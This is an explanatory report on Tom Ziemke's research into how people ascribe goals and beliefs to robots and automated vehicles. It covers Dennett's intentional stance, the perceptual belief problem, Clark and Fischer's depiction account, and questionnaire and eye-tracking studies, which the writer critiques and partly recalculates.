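# Tom Ziemke on why people need to understand robots and their intentions

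## Ziemke's argument and the ideas behind it

Tom Ziemke is a cognitive scientist at Linköping University in Sweden who studies how people make sense of robots. These include social robots, which are built to interact with people, and automated vehicles, which drive themselves for all or part of a trip. Ziemke argues that anyone who shares a room or a street with such a machine has to anticipate what it will do, and that people do this largely by treating it as an agent with goals and beliefs. He considers this habit useful but risky, because a robot does not perceive the world as a person does.

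Ziemke came to the question from computer science. In an interview with ELLIIT, a Swedish research centre for information technology that supports his work, he says he began working on neural networks a bit more than thirty years ago. He first applied them to radar images, and later used both networks and robots as models of human cognition. The work on cognition led him to ask what it takes for a machine to have a body in the sense that matters for thinking. In *Are Robots Embodied?*, he distinguished five notions of embodiment, only one of which is having a physical body. In the last ten to fifteen years he has turned to how people "interpret – and misinterpret" robots and related technology. According to Linköping University's *Tom Ziemke* page, he has been professor of cognitive systems since 2016 and heads the Cognition & Interaction Lab.

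Between 2015 and 2019 he also took part in AIR, a Swedish project on how people and autonomous systems recognise each other's actions and intentions. The University of Skövde's project description, *Interaction between humans and autonomous systems*, describes this mutual recognition as crucial to safety and public acceptance. The settings it names are assistive robots in the home, transport vehicles in industry, and automated vehicles in public traffic. Ziemke's argument concerns one side of this recognition, how people understand the actions and intentions of machines.

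### Three ways to predict a machine

The main idea comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked how someone might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer and distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for doing so. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) describes these stances before presenting its questionnaire about a robot in a kitchen.

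The physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, as when someone sees snow piled on a roof and expects the roof to give way. This is hopeless for a computer, which has far too many relevant physical variables. The design stance means predicting from knowledge of how a thing is built, including its program. Someone who knew a chess program exactly could work out its reply to any move by following its instructions by hand. Dennett thought the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That leaves the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational player who wants to win and expecting the best move the rules allow. A player who notices that she has left her queen undefended can expect to lose it without knowing anything about the code.

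Dennett broke the intentional stance down into steps. The observer first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. She then works out what beliefs, and next what desires, it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Working out beliefs is trivial in chess, because both players can see the whole position, but on a street the observer has to infer what the other party has noticed.

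Thellman and colleagues apply this reasoning to robots. Robots in homes and traffic will have to cope with so many situations that it will often be difficult or impossible to predict their behavior from their design. In many cases, people will then be able to rely only on interpreting the robot as an intentional system. A passer-by reaches that point sooner than Dennett's chess player does. Programmers cannot predict a program's behavior from its design when it is too complex, but a passer-by has never seen the robot's program and so cannot do this even when the program is simple.

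This is a little too strong, because people ride in lifts without knowing the mechanism or thinking about what the lift believes. A rough idea of what a thing is for is often enough. Ziemke and Thellman (2023), in *How puzzling is the social artifact puzzle?*, accept that this applies to driverless cars. A pedestrian could take the design stance and assume that such vehicles are designed to detect people and not to harm them. But they reply that she must still judge whether this particular car has detected her. The reply seems right, and it makes the choice of stance less important to the argument, because on either stance she needs to know what the car's sensors have registered, which she cannot see. Thellman and Ziemke use the term "perceptual belief problem" for the difficulty of judging what a robot has perceived and therefore "knows".

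### Ascribed and genuine intentionality

In philosophy, "intentionality" is the property mental states have of being about something. A belief that the shop is closed, for example, is about the shop. Intentions to act are only one example of intentionality.

The American philosopher John Searle used the word "intentionality" for a property of an agent's own mind. Thellman and colleagues quote him as saying that a person's beliefs, desires, intentions and perceptions relate them to the rest of the world, and that minds evolved to establish that relation. The intentional stance, by contrast, is taken by an observer, who may predict a thing's behavior correctly by ascribing beliefs to it even if it has none.

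Thellman and colleagues illustrate the gap with a cartoon in which Donald Duck angrily chases the chipmunks Chip and Dale, who are trying to steal his pancakes. Viewers understand that Donald is angry, why, and what he means to do about it, without needing to believe that he exists or loves pancakes. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel had shown that viewers saw human-like actions and intentions even in the movements of simple geometric shapes.

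Separating the two senses allows Ziemke and his colleagues to study what people ascribe to robots without first deciding whether robots have minds. Dennett distinguished the two less sharply. He held, roughly, that a system has beliefs in the only sense that matters if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. Ziemke's argument depends on the stance as a strategy for predicting behaviour, but not on this further claim.

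The owner of a robot who says that it "wants" to recharge may mean it literally, may mean it as a figure of speech, or may never have considered the difference. Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, argues for studying people's beliefs about whether robots' mental states are real, and suggests that these beliefs may affect how human-like a robot seems. Ziemke's group has since taken up the subject with Datteri in a 2026 conference paper, listed by Linköping University, on whether people are realists, anti-realists or agnostics about robot minds.

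### The argument step by step

Ziemke argues in "Understanding robots", a short article published in *Science Robotics* in 2020, that people need to understand robots and their intentions in order to interact with them. The first study he cites, from the same issue, is about the brain activity of people who judge robots.

In that study, *The human brain reveals resting state activity patterns…*, Bossi, Willemse and colleagues (2020) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They recorded each participant at rest before introducing the task. The participants then viewed scenes of a humanoid robot called iCub performing everyday actions and chose between descriptions of its behaviour, some in mental terms and others in mechanical terms. *What is your attitude towards a humanoid robot?*, an account of the work from the Italian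 Institute of Technology (IIT), gives an example of each kind, saying that iCub "wants to draw something" or "optimizes grip for small objects".

Resting brain activity in the beta band, a range of medium-fast rhythms, differed between people who later leaned towards mental descriptions and people who leaned towards mechanical ones. Bossi and colleagues liken the pattern to activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is active when a person has no task. Earlier work had linked this network to social thinking. During the decisions, activity in the gamma band, which is faster than beta, suggested a connection with theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others.

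This partly supports Ziemke's argument. It is evidence that people are biased before the robot has done anything, which makes their interpretation worth studying in its own right. But some participants leaned towards the mechanical reading, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can rely only on the intentional stance. Deciding which description suits a scene is also a different task from predicting what a robot will do next.

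Drawn together from the 2017 paper, the 2023 publications and the interview, the argument runs as follows.

1. People increasingly share physical spaces with robots, automated vehicles among them. (Empirical.)
2. To act safely and smoothly in those spaces, people have to anticipate what the robots will do. (Partly empirical: how much they must anticipate depends on the robot and the place.)
3. People anticipate robots, to a large extent, by ascribing goals and beliefs to them. (Empirical.)
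4. Robots have bodies and senses unlike those of humans, so a robot may stand in the same street as a person without perceiving the same things. (Empirical, and a matter of engineering.)
5. Ascriptions that people model on other people can therefore go wrong. (This follows from 3 and 4. How often they go wrong, and how badly, is empirical.)
6. Designers should therefore help people to ascribe the right things. (A recommendation, which rests on 5 and on the assumption that design can make a difference.)

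Few people would dispute that robots are spreading or that their sensors differ from eyes and ears. The argument depends mostly on the claim that people ascribe goals and beliefs to robots and use those ascriptions to anticipate behaviour. Evidence for the first part of that claim is plentiful. Ziemke and Thellman point to a 2022 review of 155 studies of mental state attribution to robots, which they wrote with Maartje de Graaf. The review covers what prompts people to attribute mental states, such as a robot's appearance and behaviour or the person's age and motivation. It also covers the reported effects, which include greater predictability and trust, more mental effort, and more moral concern for the robot. Ziemke and Thellman say researchers know relatively little about the mechanism behind these attributions.

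Thellman and colleagues cite some suggestive laboratory evidence that people use these ascriptions. In one experiment, people shifted their gaze to the apparent goal of a robot's action before the robot carried it out, which suggests anticipation. In another, people were more inclined to share attention with a robot when they treated it as an intentional system. However, a brain-imaging study did not find the neural signature of the intentional stance when people played against artificial agents, although the game was only rock-paper-scissors.

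Thellman and colleagues also leave open whether a robot's shape matters. Heider and Simmel's result suggests a general mechanism that any object can trigger if it moves in the right way. Research on the mirror system, brain areas that respond both when a person acts and when she watches another act, suggests that physical resemblance matters. In one study, people watched mouth movements by humans, monkeys and dogs, and the activity was weaker for species less like humans. If resemblance matters, people should find a humanoid easier to understand than a lawnmower or a car, and Ziemke's argument would need different versions for different machines.

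### Disbelief and belief

In *Understanding Social Robots*, an article in *Artificial Life*, Ziemke (2023) notes that researchers in embodied AI, who study intelligence by building agents that sense and move, commonly regard robots as an answer to critics such as Searle. These critics had objected that the symbols inside a conventional program mean nothing to the program. A robot lawnmower steers around obstacles and approaches its charging station more or less reliably, so perhaps its internal states are about obstacles and charging stations in some modest way. Ziemke is willing to consider calling this a form of artificial intentionality, but he cautions that sharing a physical environment with people does not put a robot in the same perceptual and social world.

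He concludes that people who deal with such machines need a "suspension of disbelief" to interpret the robot as an intentional agent and anticipate its behavior. Samuel Taylor Coleridge coined the phrase for readers who go along with a fiction. People also need a "suspension of belief", which means keeping in mind that the robot's intentionality differs fundamentally from that of a living body.

The lawnmower shows how suspending disbelief can be useful. Suppose the mower stops with half the lawn uncut and heads for its charger in the corner of the garden. Its owner thinks it wants to recharge. She predicts that it will go to the charger, stay a while and come back to finish, so she moves her chair out of its path. Her predictions are good even though she knows nothing about the voltage threshold that triggered the return.

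Then the mower turns away from a flowerpot, and she thinks that it has seen the pot. If this is a simple model that detects obstacles by bumping into them, she is wrong. The mistake is harmless until she relies on it. If she believes the mower can see a flowerpot, she will also expect it to see and stop for a garden hose or a hand reaching for a ball, but a hose may lie too low to trigger the bump sensor. Waving at the mower won't stop it either, because nothing in the machine responds to gestures. The goal she ascribed to the mower was useful, but the belief she ascribed to it misled her. She had worked out that belief by following Dennett's recipe and asking what anyone in the mower's position would notice.

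So the owner has to keep the intentional stance even while suspending belief, or she would lose its good predictions along with the bad. She must go on ascribing goals to the mower but ascribe only the beliefs that its sensors could support. That requires knowing something about the sensors, which brings back part of the design stance. An owner can read the manual, but a visitor to the garden can't be expected to, which is why the recommendation about design matters. Ziemke told ELLIIT that the applied question is how to make robots engaging and easy to deal with in human-like ways without raising unrealistic expectations. Those two aims can conflict, since a feature that encourages people to treat a robot as an agent may also encourage them to assume it has human senses.

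### A rival account: robots as depictions

Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language at Stanford University, and Kerstin Fischer, who studies human–robot interaction at the University of Southern Denmark, start instead from the observation that people talk to social robots as if to living beings while knowing all along that they are machines. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), they call this the "social artifact puzzle". They propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of an agent, as they do a puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy.

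On their account, any depiction involves three things that viewers distinguish and map onto one another. For Michelangelo's *David*, these are the block of marble, the statue it forms when shaped to represent a man, and the biblical David, whom the viewer imagines about to fight Goliath. Honda's humanoid Asimo is likewise a machine, a prop, and a character who likes to kick footballs. Someone who plays football with Asimo joins in the pretence that the character is there while remaining aware of the prop.

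Clark and Fischer's best evidence is how quickly people switch between treating a robot as a character and treating it as a machine. When a serving robot called Smooth brought water to three Danes and said "Cheers!", one of them raised her glass and answered "Cheers". She then tilted her head towards her friends and spoke to them in Danish, which would have been rude if a person had just addressed her in English. People also vary in how willing they are to join in. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78% of people returned Smooth's greeting, while 40% returned a robotic wheelchair's greeting in a laboratory. In a study of 90 children and teenagers who had met a robot called Robovie, 60% said that it had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer explain this by saying that the participants attributed feelings to the character but had the machine in mind when they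 said it could be sold.

Ziemke and Thellman find all this less puzzling than Clark and Fischer do, and consider the three scenes needlessly complex. Their test case is a pedestrian who meets a driverless car at a crossing and wonders whether it has seen her and intends to stop. It seems unlikely that the car depicts a human driver, since she cannot see the software, and it is odd to say that the car depicts a self-driving car. They think it simpler to distinguish between the physical car and what people attribute to it. They also see nothing irrational in treating a known machine as an agent if that makes the machine easier to deal with. The philosophers Walter Veit and Heather Browning, in another commentary on the article, add that Dennett's stances can also explain the switching, since Beth takes the intentional stance to the robot one moment and the design stance the next. They regard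 the two accounts as complementary.

In their reply, Clark and Fischer grant that both stances have merit, but they reject the crossing as an example. They argue that the car and the pedestrian try to predict each other without communicating, so the encounter is not a social interaction. They also maintain that talk of a car "seeing" someone is metaphor, and that the pedestrian would say so if anyone asked her whether it literally sees. The point about metaphor does little to weaken Ziemke's argument, because his side made the same concession with Donald Duck and a metaphor can still guide a prediction. Excluding the crossing is fair enough for a theory of social robots, but it leaves Ziemke's central case without an explanation. Clark and Fischer do better with Beth's toast, since ascribing goals and beliefs to Smooth helps to predict where it will drive but gives no obvious reason to toast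 it.

The two accounts overlap but make different predictions. If people ascribe goals and beliefs to anticipate movement, they should do so with a machine that nobody designed as a character, such as the lawnmower, much as they do with a humanoid. If they are instead responding to a depicted character, they have little to respond to in the lawnmower, and their talk of its goals and beliefs should be thin and casual. Clark and Fischer also insist that people try to attribute the mental states they think the maker wants them to attribute. Two groups should then interpret the same movement differently if one is told the robot is a pet and the other that it is a receptionist. Ziemke's view implies that the robot's behaviour should matter more, but it doesn't rule out some influence from the introduction.

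The difference matters most in practice when a mistake could hurt someone. If people only pretend that a robot is an agent, as an audience pretends that Polonius has died in *Hamlet*, they should stop when their own safety is at stake and think about the machine instead. If they treat it as an agent in order to predict what it will do, they should rely on that method most when they are at risk, even though it can mislead them. There is some evidence that it does. In a third commentary, Britta Wrede, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and Sören Krach cite a 2021 study in which people who saw a robot as more human-like understood its mistakes less well and worked with it less successfully. That is a correlation, and Clark and Fischer can accommodate part of it, because they too hold that people infer abilities from visible features. The small humanoid Nao, for example, has eyes, but its cameras are in its forehead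 and mouth. Someone who depends on Nao to notice her may well try to catch its eye. On Clark and Fischer's account, she should be able to stop and consider where the cameras are as readily as Beth turned from the robot to her friends.

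## How people explain what robots do: questionnaire studies

If people make sense of robots by treating them as agents, they should explain a robot's actions in much the same terms as a person's. Ziemke's group tested this with two questionnaires, one about a robot in a kitchen and one about a driverless car. On average, people answered much the same way about humans and machines, but they disagreed with each other a good deal, especially about the car.

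### A cook called Ellis

In the 2017 study, Thellman and colleagues showed 90 university students in Sweden pictures of a cook called Ellis. 47 of the students saw Ellis as a woman, and the other 43 saw Ellis as a humanoid robot. Both groups read the same eight captions. In the four positive ones, Ellis mops the floor, makes a fantastic cake, gets a tip from the dinner guests and is happy to be in the kitchen. In the four negative ones, Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner, burns the cake, breaks a glass and is frustrated over cooking.

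The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). They also rated how plausible seven possible causes of the behaviour were: a conscious goal, an action, an outcome, an uncontrollable event, a temporary state, a disposition, or something about a person or object nearby. These causes come from psychologists Böhm and Pfister's model of how laypeople explain human behaviour.

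The students rated the woman's and the robot's behavior as almost equally intentional, with means of 4.14 and 4.16. They rated the robot as having slightly less control over what it did (4.08 against 4.61), most noticeably over lying and being happy. In five of the eight cases, they also found a disposition a less plausible cause of the robot's behavior than of the woman's. This may be because the Swedish term in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", and some students may have been reluctant to attribute a personality to a robot.

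Thellman and colleagues report that 46 of 58 explanation ratings did not differ significantly between the groups and that 12 did. But seven causes and eight behaviours make 56 ratings, so the split would be either 44 to 12 or 46 to 10. Either way, about four fifths of the ratings did not differ significantly. A more serious limitation is that groups of this size can reveal only fairly large differences. The smallest significant difference was nearly half a standard deviation, and the study would have missed most differences much smaller than that.

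The paper also contradicts itself about the bad behaviours. According to the results section, students rated three of the four as less intentional when the robot did them, but according to the discussion, they rated three of the four as more intentional. The published numbers support the discussion. Students found a conscious goal a more plausible cause when the robot burned the cake (2.3 against 1.4 for the woman), broke the glass (2.5 against 1.6) or felt frustrated (3.8 against 2.2). The overall means also support it. The good behaviours averaged 5.40 for the woman and 5.00 for the robot, so the bad ones must have averaged about 2.88 for the woman and 3.32 for the robot.

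So the nearly identical overall means overstate how similarly students judged the robot and the woman. Students saw the robot's good behaviour as a little less intentional than the woman's and its bad behaviour as a little more so, and the two differences cancelled out. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see humanoids as more malevolent and less helpful than humans. But the lie, the most malevolent thing Ellis does, counts against this, because students found a conscious goal, if anything, slightly less plausible when the robot lied than when the woman did (5.4 against 5.8). It fits the results better that students were less sure how to interpret the robot's behaviour, so their answers varied more and the averages moved towards the middle of the scale.

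### A car with nobody in it

In *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) asked 49 people the same ten questions. Most of the participants were recruited on the Linköping campus. They saw photographs of a car in traffic, which had a man at the wheel for 26 participants and an empty driver's seat for the other 23. In four of the eight scenes the car met a pedestrian or cyclist at a crossing, in two it dealt with another car in a car park, and two were about whether it had enough charge.

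Mean intentionality was 4.32 with a driver and 4.42 without. Petrovych and colleagues count 58 explanation ratings, but their design gives 56. They found three significant differences, about as many as 56 tests would produce by chance, but one of them was large, in the ratings of a goal as the cause of a bad state.

The drift towards the middle appears here too. The table shows mean intentionality in both studies. An asterisk marks a figure that the papers do not give, calculated from the other two in its row.

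| Who or what acted | Good behaviours | Bad behaviours | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in the kitchen | 5.40 | 2.88* | 4.14 |
| Robot in the kitchen | 5.00 | 3.32* | 4.16 |
| Car with a driver | 5.67* | 2.97 | 4.32 |
| Car without a driver | 5.13* | 3.71 | 4.42 |

People still distinguished deliberate behaviour from accidents when a machine acted, but less sharply. For the cars, the gap between good and bad behaviours shrank from about 2.7 points to 1.4.

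When Petrovych and colleagues asked the driverless group whether they had noticed that nobody was driving, only 17 of the 23 said yes. The other six may have been rating an ordinary car, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. The wording of the questions could have the same effect, because both groups rated "the car's behavior", which could refer to the man's intentions or the car's when a man was driving.

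### How far two people agree

Petrovych and colleagues also measured how much participants agreed with one another about which behaviours were intentional. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was .96 for the car with a driver and .80 for the car without one. By the usual conventions, .80 is still good.

These figures describe averaged ratings, however. They estimate how closely the group's average would match the average of another group of the same size. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a large enough group can produce a stable average even if its members barely agree. A standard formula gives the agreement to expect between single raters:

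r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

Here R is the agreement of the averaged ratings, k is the number of raters and r is the agreement between individuals. For the car with a driver, R is .96 and k is 26, so r is .96 / (26 − 24), or .48. For the driverless car, R is .80. The published statistics imply that this R was based on 22 of the 23 participants, so r is .80 / (22 − 16.8), or about .15. The paper does not include this conversion, which was done for this report.

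An r of .15 means that only about 15% of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviours that the raters agreed on. The rest came from differences between the raters or from noise. The estimate is rough because there were only eight behaviours. The published 95% intervals convert to .26 to .79 with a driver and .05 to .38 without, which overlap.

The kitchen study shows a smaller drop in the same direction. Agreement about intentionality was .99 for the woman and .97 for the robot, but these nearly equal figures convert to roughly .68 and .43 between individuals. Thellman and colleagues took the high figures to mean that students were highly confident in treating the robot as an intentional system. However, the figures measure how much the students agreed with each other, not how confident they were, and .43 is a modest level of agreement.

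For Ziemke's purposes, the individual figures matter more than the averages. A pedestrian facing a driverless car at a crossing relies on her own judgment, so it doesn't help her if fifty people would be right on average.

Participants' averaged ratings of a conscious goal as the cause of the car's behaviour agreed fairly well even when the car was driverless (.83, against .94 with a driver). Agreement on whether something in the car's surroundings had caused its behaviour fell from .64 with a driver to slightly below zero without one. People seem to have shared a sense of what the driverless car was trying to do but not of what it was reacting to. The perceptual belief problem would lead one to expect this difficulty, although a single question in a small study is weak evidence for it.

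### Explanations in people's own words

People rated ready-made explanations for Ellis and the car, but Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues let people write their own in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024). They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, with one car in blue. In one, the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians on the other side.

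Fifty-four people in the United States each watched seven of the animations. For each one, they were asked to describe what the blue car did, explain why it did this rather than something else to reach its goal, explain what influenced it, and describe changes that would make it act differently. Half of them read about a "self-driving car" throughout, and half about a "car". Another 382 people then rated the explanations, but not the descriptions of what the car did. They rated how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, and how satisfying, complete and detailed it was.

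Explanations that seemed to refer more to goals, desires or intentions were rated higher, and this predicted quality better than references to other road users or to the road layout. Writers also used words of purpose in 38% of the plain descriptions, although nobody had asked them about purpose, saying for example that the car waited "to let" someone pass. That percentage is approximate because Gyevnar and colleagues searched for key phrases, including "need to" and "have to", which often express a constraint rather than a purpose.

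People also use mechanical explanations. Questions about what had influenced the car produced answers as good as questions about its purpose did, and 73% of the explanations mixed at least two kinds. One person wrote that the blue car "saw the crossing" and stopped for the pedestrians to cross. Gyevnar and colleagues class the seeing as a mechanistic cause and the stopping as purposeful. In Ziemke's terms, the seeing is a perceptual belief, which the person attributed to the car with no evidence except that it slowed down.

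Whether the writers had read about a "self-driving car" or a "car" made no detectable difference to the quality of their explanations or to how much purpose the raters found in them. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people have no qualms about ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to automated vehicles. Their result is a little narrower, because only the writers got different labels, while the rating form called the blue car self-driving for everybody. The study shows that people write about the two kinds of car in the same way, but leaves open whether readers would find talk of purpose more acceptable if they thought a human was driving. Still, it supports the averages in the Linköping studies with richer material and many more participants.

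### Four questions about robot minds

A student's high mark for the robot's cake does not reveal whether she thinks the robot has intentions. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, argue that researchers keep running together four questions:

1. Do robots have minds?
2. Do people think that robots have minds?
3. Which mental states do people ascribe to robots?
4. Does ascribing mental states to a robot help people to predict what it will do?

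Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The experimenters in the rock-paper-scissors brain-imaging study varied what players believed about their opponent and concluded that the players had not taken the intentional stance towards the artificial one. Thellman and Ziemke think this conclusion confuses what people believe about a machine's mind with what they ascribe to it. People can ascribe motives to a machine without believing that it has any, as they do with Donald Duck.

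Thellman and Ziemke consider it beyond dispute that people ascribe mental states to robots, but researchers disagree about which ones. One group found that people ascribe planning and memory to robots but not feelings such as fear and pain. Another found that people deny robots only pleasant or unpleasant states, so they may say that a robot sees red but not that it feels anger. In a third study, participants could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified the location", and they preferred to avoid mental terms altogether. Thellman and Ziemke blame part of this confusion on direct questions, which people can take to be about whether robots really have mental states. Someone who has just described a robot in mental terms may deny that it has a mind when asked outright.

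Thellman and Ziemke consider the fourth question central. Someone can say that a thermostat wants the room at a certain temperature and knows that it has got colder, but she could predict what the thermostat will do just as well without saying so. According to Dennett, she could not predict a chess computer's moves without taking the intentional stance. Where a given robot falls between the two is an empirical matter, and Thellman and Ziemke concede that their own studies of 2017 and 2018 did not address it.

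### Does it matter whether people think the minds are real?

Thellman and Ziemke also wrote that whether people believe a robot's mental states are real does not seem to affect how well they predict its behavior. Thellman and Ziemke said they knew of no evidence for such an effect. Edoardo Datteri, of the University of Milano-Bicocca, objected in 2025 that a lack of evidence is a good reason to investigate the question.

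Datteri's objection starts from the claim that attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it. Someone who says that the vacuum cleaner "thinks" the kitchen is dirty, purely to predict where it will go, is accepting a premise for the sake of argument rather than attributing a belief. If he is right about what "attribute" means, asking what people attribute to robots is much the same as asking what they think robots have.

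Ziemke could reply that prediction only needs the kind of acceptance Datteri describes, and to that extent the dispute is about terminology. But Datteri also makes the empirical suggestion that people who regard human minds as real and robot minds as a useful fiction may find robots less human-like, and how human-like a robot seems affects how people deal with it. The main question is whether two people who ascribe the same goals and beliefs to a robot, but disagree about whether these are real, would expect it to do different things. Dennett's view implies that they would not, since they would reason from the same premises.

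Datteri and the Linköping group have since begun to study this together. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish-speaking adults which of three positions was closest to their own. 71% chose the statement that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 24% said they did not know, and just under 5% (three people) said that today's robots have them. Asked about robots in principle, including future ones, 52% said that robots cannot have thoughts and intentions, 30% did not know, and 18% said that robots can.

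The participants then rated 15 statements about thinking, such as whether insects can think and whether thinking requires a nervous system, and chose again. Sixty of the 66 kept their position on robots in principle. The researchers take this as a sign that people hold real beliefs about this, since they could easily revise something they had accepted only for the sake of argument. But a short exercise within a single questionnaire is limited evidence, and people may have wanted to be consistent. The wording may also have skewed the figures for today's robots, because the word "genuine" appears only in the option that denies them thoughts. Someone who thinks that robots have thoughts of a sort could still choose that option.

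If Ziemke's students in 2017 thought similarly, most of them rated the intentions of a robot they believed had none. That would fit the claim that people can ascribe mental states without believing in them. But nobody has asked the same people both sets of questions, and the 2026 study did not ask anyone to predict a robot's behaviour, so Datteri's suggestion remains untested.

### What the pictures leave out

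Readers can get much of their interpretation from a caption. Saying that Ellis is frustrated already ascribes a mental state, and saying that Ellis lies ascribes an intention to deceive, so the students were partly rating the sentence. Clark and Fischer could add that the students were rating a character played by the robot in the picture, since Ellis has a name, a job and a mood. The car and the animations are harder to explain that way. In the animations, people had only the movements and a destination to go on.

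People may also ascribe a goal to a robot without expecting it to act on that goal. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, points out that questionnaires that ask people to choose between mental and mechanical descriptions of a picture measure only whether they ascribe mental states. They don't measure whether people make Dennett's further assumption that the system will act rationally on those states. A pedestrian may believe that an approaching car wants to avoid hurting her and still step back, because she thinks machines sometimes do senseless things. Similarly, the ratings of Ellis and the car show that people find a goal plausible as a cause, but not what they would expect the machine to do next.

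Participants also judged behaviour that they already knew about. Anyone can explain why a car stopped once they have read in a caption that it did, but a pedestrian has to decide what to do before she knows whether it will stop. Her decision can be wrong, whereas a question about how intentional it is to burn a cake has no wrong answer. Participants could all agree about what a car's sensors had detected and still be wrong, and this kind of questionnaire would not reveal the error. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, since they measured how satisfying people found an explanation but not whether it helped anyone anticipate what the car would do.

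Thellman and Ziemke argue that to find out whether the intentional stance works on robots, researchers must at least record people's predictions and be able to trace them to particular mental states they attributed to the robot. They propose borrowing the false-belief task from developmental psychology, in which a participant can predict an agent's behavior correctly only by keeping track of what the agent has and has not seen.

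## Whether people can predict robots: eye-tracking experiments

Someone can be right about a robot's goal and still mispredict what it will do, like the owner who expects her lawnmower to stop for a garden hose. This perceptual belief problem limits how much anthropomorphism can help people deal with robots. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke (2021) argue that this problem makes robots hard to explain. A person who cannot judge what a robot knows about the room they share will have trouble talking to it about objects there and, Thellman and Ziemke add, adapting to events in the room.

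In 2019, Thellman and Ziemke imagined a busy street with three robots in it. The first detects objects behind walls and vehicles, the second cannot see through glass, and the third senses roughly what a human would. If all three are trying not to bump into anyone, a woman standing behind a parked van can correctly ascribe that goal to each of them, but only the first can allow for her before she steps out. Thellman and Ziemke suspected that people judge what a robot perceives by starting from what they would perceive themselves and then adjusting for the particular robot. If so, their mistakes should lean towards assuming that the robot perceives what a human would.

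### Why a false belief makes a better test

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner developed the false-belief task in 1983 from a suggestion Dennett made in 1978. A character sees where an object is and then leaves. The participant watches someone move the object, then has to say where the character will look for it.

If the character had seen the move, a participant could answer correctly by naming the object's real location, without thinking about the character. When the character has missed the move, that answer is wrong, so a wrong prediction points to a particular mistake about what the character believes. The ratings of Ellis and the car could not reveal such a mistake.

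Adults find the false-belief task easy when the character is human. It is harder when the character is a robot, because the participant also has to decide what the robot could have sensed. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020), a short conference paper on the standard version of the task, states its result in its title.

Researchers can ask participants what they expect a robot to do, or infer it from where they look. Eye tracking lets researchers avoid asking what the robot "thinks", a question that might itself suggest to participants that the robot has thoughts.

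### A ball behind a curtain

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, tracked the eyes of 155 people who watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In the first experiment, a ball lay in the left of two baskets in front of the robot. An experimenter drew a curtain between the robot and the baskets and silently moved the ball to the right one. When someone then asked the robot where the ball was, it answered by pointing. If a viewer looked at one of the robot's arms before it moved, her gaze showed which basket she expected the robot to choose.

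Of the 30 people who saw a blackout curtain, 13 looked at an arm in time, and 11 of those looked at the left one, so they expected the robot to have missed the move. Of another 30 who saw a clear shower curtain, 10 looked at an arm in time, and 4 of those expected the robot to have missed the move.

Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people assume a robot has human-like sight. The blackout curtain result fits that conclusion, but it would also fit people thinking sensibly about cameras, because an ordinary camera can't see through a blackout curtain either. The clear curtain result fits less well, because anyone who assumed the robot had human-like sight should have expected it to see the ball move, and only six of the ten did. The participants may have been unsure what the robot could see, though Thellman and Ziemke acknowledge that ten glances are too few to tell.

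The second experiment tested whether viewers thought the robot could hear the ball being moved. It used the blackout curtain again, but the containers now made distinctive sounds, so a person could tell where the ball had gone by listening. Only eight of the 30 viewers looked at an arm in time, and they all looked at the same one. The paper is inconsistent about what this means. It defines a look to the left as a sign that the viewer thinks the robot can't hear the move, but it reports that all eight looked left and concludes that they thought the robot could hear it.

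If "left" is a slip for "right", all eight viewers credited the robot with a fairly sophisticated human ability. Thellman and Ziemke read the result this way, and it is their main reason for calling people's human-centred assumptions strong. If "left" is correct, the viewers who heard the sounds expected much the same as those who watched the silent version.

### Watching the robot and reading about it

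For the third experiment, the people who had seen the two silent versions went on watching, for five trials in all. The robot now consistently did what a person could not or would not do. Behind the blackout curtain it always pointed to the ball, and behind the clear one it always pointed to the wrong basket. These are the shares of glances that correctly anticipated it:

| Trial | Glances | Correct |
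|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | .26 |
| 2 | 22 | .64 |
| 3 | 26 | .73 |
| 4 | 20 | .75 |
| 5 | 26 | .69 |

Thellman and Ziemke found a significant upward trend (p = .003) and say that people can gradually "tune in" to a robot's senses. "Gradually" seems the wrong word, since most of the improvement came after a single viewing. Even on the fifth trial, nearly a third of the glances were wrong. The trend test also treats the 117 glances as if each came from a different person, but they all came from the same 60 people.

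It is also unclear what the viewers learned. A viewer could predict well by noticing that this robot always points to the ball, or always to the empty basket, without considering what it sees. That rule wouldn't help predict what the robot would do in tasks other than pointing at baskets. To test whether viewers had learned what the robot could see, the experimenters would have needed to change the task and check whether the predictions were still accurate.

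The fourth experiment tested whether telling people about the robot helps them predict it. Sixty-five new participants watched the blackout, clear and noisy scenes in that order. Before each scene, 32 of them read a sentence or two about the robot, for example that it "CAN see through structures that are non-transparent to humans". The other 33 read nothing. The readers got 24 of 38 glances right (63%) and the others 16 of 36 (44%), a difference that was not significant (p = .106). In the blackout scene alone, the readers did 42 percentage points better (p = .020).

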